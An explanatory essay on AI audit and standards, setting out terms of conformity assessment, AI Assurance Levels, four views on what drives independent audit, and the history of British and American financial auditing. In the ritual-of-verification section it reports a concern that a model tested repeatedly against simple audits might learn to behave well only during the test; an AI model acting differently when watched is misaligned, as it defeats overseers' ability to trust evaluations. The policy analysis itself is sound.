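# How self-regulation of AI systems evolves into independent audit and formal standards

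## Self-assessment, independent audit and formal standards explained

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly test those systems themselves and publish their own reports of the results. In older industries, outsiders do part of this work. Accounting firms examine company accounts and independent laboratories test children's products, usually against established written requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers, campaigners and AI companies have called for something similar in AI. Many people expect companies to write rules for themselves first, then let outsiders check their work, then agree on standards that the law eventually adopts.

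Whether industries develop in that order is an open question, and loose vocabulary makes it harder to answer. Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI* that people often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system to make it misbehave) interchangeably. Assurance is the broadest of these terms, covering any way of measuring and communicating how far a system or company deserves trust.

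One example illustrates most of the distinctions between self-assessment, independent audit and formal standards. In it, a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold), announces that its new model cannot give anyone expert help with a biological weapon. The example is realistic, since *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of such developers, gives nearly the same sentence as a sample safety claim. Anyone relying on the claim needs to know who could check it, what they would check it against, and why the checker should be believed.

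### Who does the checking

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint glossary from two international standards bodies. It sorts checks by the checker's stake in what is being checked.

A first party makes or supplies the thing being assessed. If a developer's own biologists question its model and the developer publishes what they found, that is first-party assurance. ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party when an outside consultant does it on the developer's behalf and under its control. Some outside work in AI is close to first-party assurance. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the uses of outside assessors, meaning that they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's own testing. For example, a virologist who writes test questions to the developer's specification adds knowledge to the result but very little independence.

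A second party uses the thing being assessed, or represents people who do. A hospital group that tries out the model before buying it is a second party. So is a regulator enforcing consumer-protection law, an example that ISO/IEC give. *Learn the Basics*, an older web page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, treats government as a fourth kind of party. Writers on AI often follow neither convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tests that British and American government institutes run before a model's release as third-party assessment. Estimates of how much third-party testing AI receives therefore depend on which convention the writer follows.

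A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. Third-party assurance of the biological-weapon claim would come from a laboratory or audit firm that the developer does not control and that is not one of its customers.

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and use a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome. A firm can be independent without being impartial, most clearly when it hopes the same client will hire it again next year. According to a set of NIST slides, the third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. The arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor is called auditee-pays.

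Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree. It depends on who chooses the systems to be examined, what questions the examiner may ask and whether the findings become public. More independent examiners tend to have less access. The developer's staff can see the training records and test the model with its safeguards off, while an outsider with no ties to the company may have only the public product. Much of the argument about AI audits concerns how to give one examiner both independence and access.

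### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators might ask the model questions about laboratory protocols and score its answers. A score of 70 per cent would not establish whether the developer's claim is true, because nobody has yet said what score would amount to expert help. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) make the same point about testing in general in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer. A test produces information about whether a product meets a requirement, and stating that the product meets it is a further step.

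An audit is a systematic examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. ISO/IEC add that the criteria must exist before the audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. To audit the biological-weapon claim, someone would first have to decide what counts as expert help, who the imagined user is and how hard testers must try to draw the ability out of the model.

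The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways an outsider can carry out an assessment. Replication means running the developer's tests again with the same prompts and scoring. A methodology review checks whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a model's answers to questions about pathogens may show that it could help build a weapon, or only that it knows microbiology well. A holistic review examines the reasoning from results to conclusion for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. These three start from the developer's own work. In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the outsider chooses the methods instead, which can include attempts to break through the model's safeguards. The approaches catch different mistakes. A methodology review can find a design flaw that replication would repeat, but not an error that appears only when the test runs.

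A claim may also apply to only some of a developer's models. A developer usually has many versions, some with fewer safeguards and some that only its own staff or particular customers can use. For example, the public version might refuse every question about pathogens while an internal version answers them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which readers mistake an auditor's correct finding about one component for a finding about the company.

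For this reason they propose four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is a check of one system over a few weeks or a small number of months, mostly through the interface by which software queries the model, with a limited amount of internal information.
- AAL-2 takes months and adds extensive internal documents, interviews across the company and a look at its wider practices.
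- AAL-3 is an engagement of several years with full access to the models' internal workings.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1 and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Two favourable reports on the same biological-weapon claim could deserve quite different amounts of trust if the audits were done at different levels. An AAL-1 auditor might well notice that the developer had scored its tests wrongly, but would be much less likely to notice that it had hidden a bad result.

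Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. When a supplier makes this statement about itself, it is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps explain that industries generally rely on declarations where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with products that fall short. An AI system that helped someone with a biological weapon could do serious harm, and a recall might not work if others had already copied the software.

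A certificate covers only what the certifier examined. Some of the best-known certificates cover management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its affairs. A developer could legitimately earn one for its risk management without any outsider ever asking its model about pathogens. Certificates also need upkeep. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has terms for repeat checks ("surveillance"), suspension and withdrawal. AI certification would probably need all three often, because developers keep changing their systems and a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

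Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor, certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. An accreditation body would check whether the laboratory that tested a model has qualified people, consistent methods and enough protection from commercial pressure, but it would not test the model again. Accreditation bodies assess one another through peer assessment, but Carnahan and Phelps note that their formal statement of compliance with the standard for accreditors is a first-party one, made by the bodies about themselves. A system built to replace self-declaration therefore still depends on it at the top. That may be tolerable in a mature field where the peers know the work well, but accreditation has hardly begun in AI. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found some certificates of competence in AI assurance on offer, but none from an organisation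 that the national accreditation service had accredited.

### From a company's own policy to a standard in law

An auditor also needs something to audit against. The rule behind the biological-weapon claim could come from four places.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer, when it likes | The model stays under a danger threshold that the developer chose |
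| Industry code | A group of companies or their association | The group | The model stays under a threshold that the members agreed on |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body, through a set procedure | The same body, through the same procedure | The model meets published requirements that any competent laboratory can apply |
| Standard that a law refers to | A standards body, with a legislature or regulator adding legal force | Either of them | Failure can bring a penalty or keep the model off the market |

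The first two rows are self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry sets and enforces itself, without legal compulsion. A legislature can add legal compulsion without writing technical rules, by requiring each developer to publish a policy and follow it. The developer still chooses the threshold, but crossing it then breaks the law.

A formal standard is a published set of requirements that a recognised body has adopted through a defined procedure, normally one that aims at consensus. The procedure does not guarantee that the requirements are strict or that they cover the right things. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a safety standard for the cord does not help a buyer worried about the heating element. They also distinguish performance standards, which specify what a product must achieve, from design standards, which specify how to build it. A performance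 standard for water pipes sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a way to test it, while a design standard might require copper of a given thickness. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave manufacturers free to find better designs.

For the biological-weapon claim, a performance standard would limit how much help the model may give under a specified test. A design standard might require the developer to remove certain papers from the training data. The test would be harder to write than one for pressure in a pipe, which makes the performance standard less attractive than it first looks. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

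Formal standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them mandatory. American regulators routinely make them mandatory, and often have private bodies do the checking. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories to check products used in workplaces, and requires those laboratories to comply with two international standards for testers and certifiers. The Federal Communications Commission requires radio transmitters to be certified by private bodies that it has approved. These arrangements name both the standard and the kind of body that does the checking. A law can also refer to standards very loosely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to describe how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices",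 but names no particular standard. That wording would be little help to an auditor checking the biological-weapon claim.

An audit mandate is a legal duty to be audited by an outsider. A legislature can create one even if no formal standard exists, but the auditor then has to measure the company against the statute or the company's own policy.

### The four-step sequence and how it can fail

Put together, these terms give the expected path from self-regulation to formal oversight.

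1. The developer sets its own rules. It decides what expert help with a biological weapon means, tests its model and reports that the model passed.
2. Outsiders check by choice. The developer invites a laboratory or auditor to examine the claim, on terms that the two of them negotiate.
3. The field adopts shared standards. Developers, auditors and others agree on how to test for the danger, and a standards body publishes the result.
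4. The law recognises the arrangement. A legislature or regulator refers to the standard, makes the audit compulsory, or does both.

This is a hypothesis about causes as well as order. Each step should make the next one easier, because outside checkers learn what is worth measuring, their practices become a standard, and lawmakers would rather adopt a working standard than invent one. Brundage and colleagues make a cautious version of the argument when they call early norms on access and disclosure a form of "soft law" that can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically require. If the same scandal prompted both the standard and the law, an industry could go through all four steps in the right order and still be weak evidence for the hypothesis.

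The sequence can stall at independent audit, because nothing in that step forces developers to move on to formal standards. Each developer may keep inviting outsiders in under its own private contract and with a different test, and they may never reach a common standard because none of them needs one.

The law can also come first. Brundage and colleagues recall that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory in the United States only after a 1937 disaster in which the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Industry can also prompt such laws. Aviation leaders championed the 1926 act that made some certification compulsory, believing that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

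The move from self-assessment to independent audit and formal standards can also reverse. A company may stop inviting outsiders, a legislature may repeal a mandate, or an outside check may decay into self-assessment while keeping its name. This last change is the hardest to see from outside. Brundage and colleagues see the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer, in an industry with a strong safety record and a long history of government approval.

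In December 2026, AI is still mostly at the first step, because most assurance about frontier models is first-party. Some developers voluntarily let outsiders test their models, but when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field a year earlier, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities were lacking, which made results hard to compare. Illinois nevertheless enacted an audit mandate for large frontier developers in July 2026, with the first audits due from January 2028. It was the first American state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Part of the fourth step has therefore come in Illinois before the third is complete.

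## Four views of how independent audit comes about

People who expect outsiders to audit AI disagree about what will make it happen. Some think companies will buy audits because investors and customers want them, while others think only a law will make audits widespread. Many business groups say audits must wait for agreed standards. Sceptics expect audits to spread in any case, but think they will mostly check paperwork.

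Much of this argument took place in 2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency. NTIA asked how companies should account for their AI systems and received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or their representatives. NTIA cannot issue binding rules, so the commenters were trying to influence laws others would write.

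### Demand from investors, customers and insurers

According to the demand view, a company will pay for an audit without any law requiring it if the audit costs less than the company loses through outsiders' doubts. Outsiders cannot check most of what a company says about itself, so investors pay less for its shares and cautious customers buy elsewhere. An audit can reduce these losses only if outsiders believe the auditor. Holders of this view think they can, because an auditor that covers up for one client risks losing the others.

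Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, made this case for company accounts, using evidence going back to the English merchant guilds of the 11th century. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, gave it some support from a later period. They found that about 80 per cent of the American public companies in their sample had an auditor in 1933, the year before federal law required annual audits. Mills (1990), in *Agency, Auditing and the Unregulated Environment*, objected that the pre-modern evidence is too thin to show that audits would exist if the law did nothing more than enforce contracts. This is a good reason to doubt the conclusion drawn from the guilds, but it does not affect the 1933 figure.

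The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI. It told NTIA that companies already offer certifications and third-party audits to attract customers, and complained that the agency's questions left out this kind of accountability.

Brundage and colleagues explain in more detail who would want an AI audit. A bank that wants to build on a frontier model probably cannot evaluate it alone, but many banks could rely on the same audit. If the model later caused harm, a bank could point to the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Insurers, some of which exclude harm from AI altogether, would have better information for pricing their policies. Careful developers would also gain, because buyers currently have no good way to distinguish them from careless competitors, who can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

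Cybersecurity already works partly like this. American law generally does not require independent security audits, according to BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, an October 2024 article from a trade association for business software companies. Customers often ask for them anyway. The law still plays some part, since a few states offer legal protection to companies that meet recognised security standards.

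The argument is weaker for harm to people who are not customers. Someone injured by a biological weapon may never have dealt with the developer whose model helped to make it, so the developer loses no sale by ignoring that person's safety. Buyers may also prefer a cheap, lenient audit to a thorough one. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the report that followed the comments, quotes one commenter who expected market incentives, if they had any effect, to favour "lax audits".

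### Compulsion by law

Supporters of compulsion think that companies in a race will drop voluntary checks as soon as the checks slow them down. The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), by Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, all critics of large technology companies, states this view most fully. Accountable Tech (2023) announced the framework on 10 August, after NTIA's deadline for comments, but the agency quoted it as an expression of a common suspicion.

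Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argue that a promise a company can withdraw is a poor substitute for a law, because AI companies had adopted ethical principles while cutting their ethics teams, ignoring internal warnings and becoming less open. They also accuse industry leaders of delaying stricter rules by supporting slow and complicated ones. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, for example, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that when OpenAI called for regulation, it asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

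These groups reject any system that relies "primarily on auditing", especially auditing by a company's own staff or by vendors under contract to it. They would ban some uses of AI outright, including predictive policing, and require companies to prove, before release, that their other systems are not harmful. They follow the example of drug approval, where roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. Independent audits would come after release, as part of annual assessments of civil rights and privacy. The auditors would have full access to the data, and the public could read the assessments.

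The framework calls auditing by contracted vendors "second-party", although ISO/IEC would count an independent auditor as a third party even if the company paid for the audit. The difference matters because a company voluntarily hiring an auditor is a success under the demand view, while these campaigners may see it as only another form of self-regulation.

Others asked NTIA more directly for mandatory measures. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, called voluntary evaluations insufficient and wanted mandatory audits, according to NTIA. EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation, called for strong federal policies on algorithmic audits in its own submission. Some companies also wanted legal requirements. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC,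 which sells assurance, proposed requiring companies to disclose any third-party assurance or state that there was none. OpenAI, by contrast, favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release.

The claim that voluntary schemes delay legislation is hard to test, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without them. Voluntary outside testing evidently did not prevent the Illinois audit mandate, but may have delayed it.

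### Standards before audits

The standards-first view starts from the premise that auditors need something to audit against. Its most careful version is in BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy Request*, submitted in June 2023. AI had few agreed standards, so two auditors could measure the same system against different benchmarks. There was also no professional body to discipline bad auditors. A company could therefore pick the auditor whose criteria and scope suited it best. BSA concluded that audits under these conditions would be unreliable and would force companies to share trade secrets and sometimes their customers' personal data.

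This is an argument against audit mandates but not against all regulation. BSA wanted a federal law requiring companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems themselves. They would keep the assessments confidential unless a regulator asked for them during an investigation. BSA thought publishing the assessments would make staff less thorough, because they would be writing for an outside audience. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that outside pressure can discourage rigorous self-examination, but concludes that companies may also judge themselves too leniently and that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

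Other business groups made similar arguments. The HR Policy Association (2023) represents the heads of human resources at nearly 400 large employers. According to the CHRO Association's summary of the submission, the group asked NTIA not to make employers undergo third-party audits and said that mature, accepted standards for judging bias and fairness did not yet exist. TechNet (2023), a technology trade group, called a mandate premature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted more research, standardisation and practitioners first.

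According to NTIA, the Chamber also said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another commenter replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing an AI system. That is certainly true for a frontier developer, but an audit could be a serious expense for a small company that adapts an existing model for one task. Many of these submissions concerned hiring tools and business software, so not all of their objections apply to the most capable models.

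A harder problem for this view is how long the wait would last. BSA repeated its position in October 2024, when the first international standard for AI management systems was already available and one for their auditors was in draft. It considered these too few, and said that even once standards exist, lawmakers should consider smaller companies and scarce computing resources. The Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, had suggested that some features of responsible AI might never suit technical standards because the technology changes quickly and has many uses. If that is true, waiting for complete standards could mean never having an audit mandate. A supporter could fairly answer that a long wait doesn't make audits without criteria more reliable.

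The precedent that BSA recommends also weakens its case. BSA presents American financial auditing, with its Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, as a source of the components that a workable mandate needs. But Congress created that board in 2002, 68 years after it first required annual audits, so mandatory auditing lacked one of its main safeguards for most of its history. The accounting scandals that led to the board do suggest that this was a mistake.

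### Audit as ritual

The British accounting scholar Michael Power gave the sceptical view its best-known form in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other institutions. Auditors could not observe most of the work there, so they checked whether each institution had a system for controlling it and kept the right records. Institutions then learned to produce records that auditors could check, sometimes at the expense of the work itself. The public took comfort from the audit without knowing how little the auditor had seen. Power called such checks rituals of verification. Even a scandal did not usually discredit them, because people responded by asking for more auditing.

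Similarly, an AI auditor could easily confirm that a developer had held every meeting its policy requires while the model went on giving dangerous answers.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that current approaches to AI auditing can be "actively harmful". A developer that controls its own audit can correct each fault as the auditors find it and then announce a clean result. The public never learns how many faults there were, and the corrections may be shallow, since further training can sometimes undo them. Manheim and colleagues call this false reassurance safety-washing. They also worry that if developers repeatedly test a system against simple audits, it might learn to behave well only during the test. This is worse than the problems in Power's account, where the institution adapts to its auditor but the thing under examination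 does not.

However, Manheim and colleagues think better institutions can solve the problem. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising its guidance as AI changes, with regulators, auditors, developers and the public taking part. Auditors would report serious failures even if the developer had since fixed them, and would publish the terms of any confidentiality agreement. Like supporters of the standards-first view, Manheim and colleagues think external audits need credible standards. But they distrust fixed standards and those that industry writes for itself, and they do not accept internal checks as a substitute for external audits. They write that it would be "farcical" for a company to refuse an outside audit of its accounts because it had checked them internally.

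A board would not necessarily fix the problem Power described. Brundage and colleagues observe that even after the reforms of 2002, financial auditors still have conflicts of interest and concentrate on procedure at the risk of missing larger problems.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues take something from each of these views. They want private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, to carry out most frontier AI audits under government supervision. Governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with new models, and a single institution doing all the auditing would hold a lot of power. But private audits without supervision could become "compliance theater". Governments would therefore set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading work. A non-profit "auditor of auditors",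 modelled on the accounting oversight board, would write detailed standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The proposal relies heavily on procurement and insurance to get companies to take part. Governments would make audits a condition of buying frontier AI systems and require the developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer could refuse the audit and lose the contract, so the audit would not quite be compulsory, though it might be nearly so for a developer that depends on government work.

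The proposal differs from the standards-first view mainly on timing, because audits would begin at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, while standards and methods were still developing. NTIA had also taken a middle position in 2024, recommending a mix of internal and independent evaluations, with legal requirements where the risks justified them. NTIA suggests that where agreed standards are missing, an auditor can weigh several factors and disclose the scope and method of the work.

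The 2026 proposal has several co-authors who work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could benefit from a larger audit market. This is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it does not make the proposal wrong. The proposal is also mainly a plan. The example of financial auditing shows that private auditors can work under public supervision, but not that AI companies and governments will choose this arrangement.

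### What each view predicts

Holders of these views seldom make explicit forecasts, but their premises imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Demand | Compulsion | Standards first | Ritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does audit spread without a law? | Yes, first among companies that need outside money or have wary customers | Only among a few willing companies, on their own terms | Patchily, until standards exist | Yes, wherever it pays to look accountable |
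| What drives it? | Investors, customers and insurers | Legislation | Agreed criteria and qualified auditors | The need to reassure the public |
| Must standards come first? | No, auditors and clients can work them out in practice | No, legislators can write clear rules themselves | Yes | No, and fixed standards may encourage box-ticking |
| Do auditors tell the truth about clients who pay them? | Usually, to protect their reputations | Not reliably | Only if companies cannot shop for lenient criteria | They may report accurately on the records and miss the danger |
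| Is AI too different for older industries to be a guide? | No, because buyers of AI also discount unproven claims | No, because the law already controls dangerous products such as medicines | Partly, because AI may change too fast for standards | No, but AI makes the old problem worse because tests go out of date |

Some evidence fits more than one view. A high rate of voluntary audits just before a mandate seems to support the demand view, but companies may have expected the law or been answering to a powerful private body. Bourveau and colleagues note that from April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked companies seeking a listing to commit to annual audits. A listing condition is not a law, but a company that wants its shares traded on the exchange has little choice. The condition counts as demand if the exchange was responding to investors, and less clearly so if it was trying to prevent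 legislation.

Audit rates are also weak evidence for or against the ritual view, because audits would be common if it were right. Better evidence comes from cases in which something other than the audit, such as a bankruptcy or a product failure, revealed what the auditors had missed or left out. The standards-first view would be weaker if early auditors had found serious faults without agreed criteria, or if standards had grown out of their work. Evidence that those auditors had examined similar companies and reached contradictory conclusions would support it.

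The speed of change in AI could make any lesson from history unreliable. Manheim and colleagues point out that a safety standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had by then replaced the underlying model and added image capabilities. Financial auditors don't have this problem when they review last year's accounts. But a company's reasons for wanting or avoiding an audit depend much less on how fast its product changes. Older industries may therefore be a better guide to whether AI companies will accept audits than to whether those audits will work.

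## How company accounts came to be independently audited

Company accounts are the best case for the view that demand alone can produce independent audits. Many British and American companies hired outside auditors for decades before any general law required it. Britain made audits compulsory, repealed the requirement and later restored it, so historians can compare what companies did with and without it.

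### Why an owner might pay for an audit

Watts and Zimmerman's agency argument concerns an owner who wants to sell shares in a company and keep running it. Buyers know that a manager who spends company money on a private luxury enjoys all of it but bears only part of the cost. Suppose the shares would be worth 100 under honest management, and buyers expect misuse to cost them 20. They will offer 80, so the owner loses 20 at the sale even if no misuse ever happens.

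If an audit costing 5 would reduce the expected misuse to 8, buyers would offer 92, and the owner would keep 87 after paying the auditor, which is 7 more than before. The owner would therefore prefer to pay for the audit even if no law requires it.

Economists call the manager the investors' agent and the loss an agency cost. Jensen and Meckling developed the general theory in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), and Watts and Zimmerman used it to explain the history of auditing. Maltby and Chandler summarise the argument in *Auditing*, a survey of historical research: the market will supply suitably independent auditors at a fair price, and "government fiat" is unnecessary.

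If buyers do not believe the auditor, they still offer 80, and an owner who has paid for the audit is left with 75. American companies seem to have looked for auditors with a reputation to protect. Bourveau and colleagues found that before the securities laws of the 1930s, companies tended to hire auditors that had many clients and did not depend heavily on a few of them.

Even a believable audit may cost the owner more than it is worth to them. If the audit in the example cost 15, the owner would lose 3 by buying it, and so would not buy it. But lenders and future investors could also have used the audited accounts, and together they might have gained much more than 3. Economists call a benefit that people can enjoy without paying for it a public good. The agency argument therefore implies that many companies will buy audits voluntarily, but not that enough of them will.

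### Britain required audits, stopped and started again

Before 1844, a British business needed a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament to become a corporation. Many businesses sold transferable shares without either, and complaints of fraud led to a parliamentary inquiry under William Gladstone. The inquiry concluded that regular audited accounts would help expose mismanagement. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let companies incorporate by registering, but required them to have auditors.

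*Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from an official British investigation of the audit market, sets out the Act's audit procedure. Directors had to give the auditors the balance sheet at least 28 days before the shareholders' meeting. The auditors then had 14 days to confirm the accounts or explain why they would not. Shareholders appointed at least one of the auditors, and if they failed to, the Board of Trade, a government department, chose one. The Act did not ensure that any auditor was independent of the directors or knew anything about accounts, and the paper describes its audit provisions as ineffective.

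Parliament dropped the audit requirement in 1856. Robert Lowe, who introduced the bill, did not want to put "the slightest obstacle" in the way of people forming limited companies. Parliament moved the audit rules into a set of model articles that a company could adopt, change or ignore. In some respects these optional rules were better than the compulsory ones. They barred directors from acting as auditors and let auditors hire accountants at the company's expense. They also called for the auditors' opinion on whether the balance sheet was "full and fair".

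The years from 1856 to 1900 are therefore a fairly good test of what companies do about audits when the law leaves the choice to them. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) reports that by 1886 professional accountants audited 725 (77 per cent) of the 943 companies on British stock exchanges whose auditors are known, though no law required these companies to use professionals. The count leaves out companies whose auditors are unknown, so it does not show how many had no auditor. *Development of the statutory financial audit* suggests that the model audit rules did not apply to many companies, perhaps most. The two findings are compatible, because listed companies had more outside investors to reassure than small private companies did.

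The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, having hidden huge losses with false balance sheets. Parliament returned to compulsory audits the next year, requiring some banks to have outside audits, although the change seems to have made little practical difference. The Companies Act of 1900 extended compulsory audits to most other companies, in terms close to those of the old model articles. Legislators therefore adopted rules that companies had been free to use for 44 years, much as the four-step sequence would predict. However, the model articles themselves came largely from the compulsory rules of 1844.

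After 1900, a company could still legally appoint an unqualified auditor. An official review in 1918 considered requiring professional qualifications but found no harm that needed a remedy. In 1947, Parliament began requiring auditors to have recognised qualifications or special experience, by which time most companies already used qualified accountants.

National accounting standards came later still. In 1967 Associated Electrical Industries, a manufacturer fighting a takeover, forecast a profit of £10 million for the year. The buyer won control and then discovered a loss of £4.5 million. Companies could account for the same transactions in very different ways, so auditors had no shared basis for deciding which profit figure was correct. In 1970 the accountants' institute set up a committee to write standards, 70 years after audits became compulsory for most companies.

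### Who the early auditors worked for

Many early British auditors were shareholders in the companies they audited. People at the time thought that shareholders would check the accounts carefully because their own money was at stake. An 1845 law included a model rule for companies created by statute, such as railways, that each auditor must own at least one share. Such an auditor could be independent of the directors, whose honesty was usually the concern, though not a third party in the modern sense.

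In practice, directors had a lot of influence over who became auditor. In 1849, a parliamentary committee was investigating railways after a speculative boom had exposed misleading and fraudulent accounts. Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, told the committee that an auditor who was not entirely independent of the directors was worse than none. The committee recommended an independent government audit, but railway directors and their allies in Parliament defeated the plan. The directors preferred to have shareholders elect auditors, who would employ a professional accountant. J. S. Tartt, a shareholder in the London & North Western Railway, complained in 1850 that directors had also promised their own bill to secure an efficient audit, then abandoned it. They left the matter to shareholders, who Tartt thought were too scattered to act.

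Several railways then adopted a "continuous audit", in which an accountant checked the books throughout the year. Edwards and West identified 69 British companies that had one in the second half of the 19th century. They argue that directors often turned it into a service for themselves. Auditors looked mainly for theft and mistakes by employees, sometimes addressed their reports to the directors and in some cases also sold them business advice. Several companies paid £300 for a continuous audit, when the average annual wage was less than £50. Some directors resisted even this scrutiny. In 1859, the directors of the Great Ship Company agreed to a continuous audit and then refused to hand over the books.

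These cases show that a company could choose to be audited without letting anyone examine its directors. They are less useful for judging how common this was, because Edwards and West found most of the companies through a newspaper database that covers little more than 1 per cent of the titles in the British Library's archive. An auditor who caught dishonest clerks also saved shareholders money, even if the auditor's instructions came from the directors.

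Shareholders sometimes controlled the audit. Maltby and Chandler describe research on the cotton mills of Oldham in the late 19th century, where each shareholder had one vote, however many shares they held. Shareholders there required audits by amateurs from their own ranks and discussed detailed accounts every quarter. Professional auditors replaced the amateurs only after groups of financiers had bought out many of the local shareholders. The new owners could monitor the mills through bank balances and spending approvals, and relied little on published accounts or audits. Switching to professional auditors therefore did not give ordinary shareholders more control.

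### American companies before the securities laws

The American evidence is more complete. Bourveau and colleagues collected the surviving annual reports of 1,528 public companies and searched them by computer for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30 per cent of the companies had an audit in 1900, and the share rose steadily to 80 per cent in 1933.

Earlier researchers had concentrated on the New York Stock Exchange. The economist George Benston counted audits among 333 of its companies for 1926 and 508 for 1934. Edwards and West put the audited share at 82 per cent for 1926 and 94 per cent by the time Congress began hearings on the 1934 law. The 1926 figure helps show whether it was really the exchange that made companies get audited, because the exchange made audits a condition of listing only in 1932, when most of its companies already had auditors.

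Bourveau and colleagues found that audit rates during these years tended to rise after corporate scandals, and that companies adopted audits somewhat faster from 1929, the year of the stock market crash. The agency argument can explain this. If a scandal makes buyers expect misuse to cost 30 instead of 20, an audit that was previously too expensive may become worth buying, even if legislators do nothing.

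Congress also required audited prospectuses for new share issues, through the Securities Act of 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which in December of that year made annual audits compulsory for most companies listed on stock exchanges. Congress had considered using government employees as auditors. The SEC Historical Society recounts that a Colonel Carter, apparently the only representative of the organised accounting profession to testify to the Senate committee, helped persuade it to rely on independent accountants instead. The profession had pointed out that independent accountants already audited almost every company on the New York exchange. Voluntary auditing therefore helped determine what kind of audit the law required, though the accountants who made this argument stood to gain from it.

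The mandate had less effect than its reputation suggests. The average audit rate was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than before, but it had been rising for decades. After Bourveau and colleagues accounted for that trend, the increase was between 4 and 6 points. When they compared companies under the mandate with companies outside it, such as those whose shares traded off the exchanges, their highest estimate was about 8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Relative to companies that already had auditors, the companies that the law forced into audits did not gain market value, and their shares did not become easier to trade.

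This is strong evidence that most American public companies did not need a law to make them hire auditors. The evidence that the mandate did little good is weaker. The newly audited companies included a few large ones, and together they may have represented about a tenth of the market's value. If the law made investors trust all companies more, comparing one group with another would miss that benefit. Bourveau and colleagues cite research by Binz and Graham, who found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements after the SEC was created. A company that published no annual report could not enter the sample, so the true audit rate before the law may have been lower than 80 per cent.

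The companies that never had an audit were, on average, larger and more profitable than the others and more likely to pay dividends, so they did not obviously have something to hide. But their shares were harder to trade, and they may have had little need to attract new investors. If so, the agency argument implies that they had little reason to pay for an audit.

### What auditors promised and what the public expected

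People who relied on audits often expected more from them than auditors were willing to promise. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap, and it is almost as old as the profession. Lawrence Dicksee's 1892 auditing textbook listed detecting fraud first among the purposes of an audit. Four years later, an English court ruled that a cotton mill's auditors had done their duty when they accepted the manager's false stock figures, because nothing had made them suspicious. One judge said that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and another said that counting stock was not part of an auditor's job.

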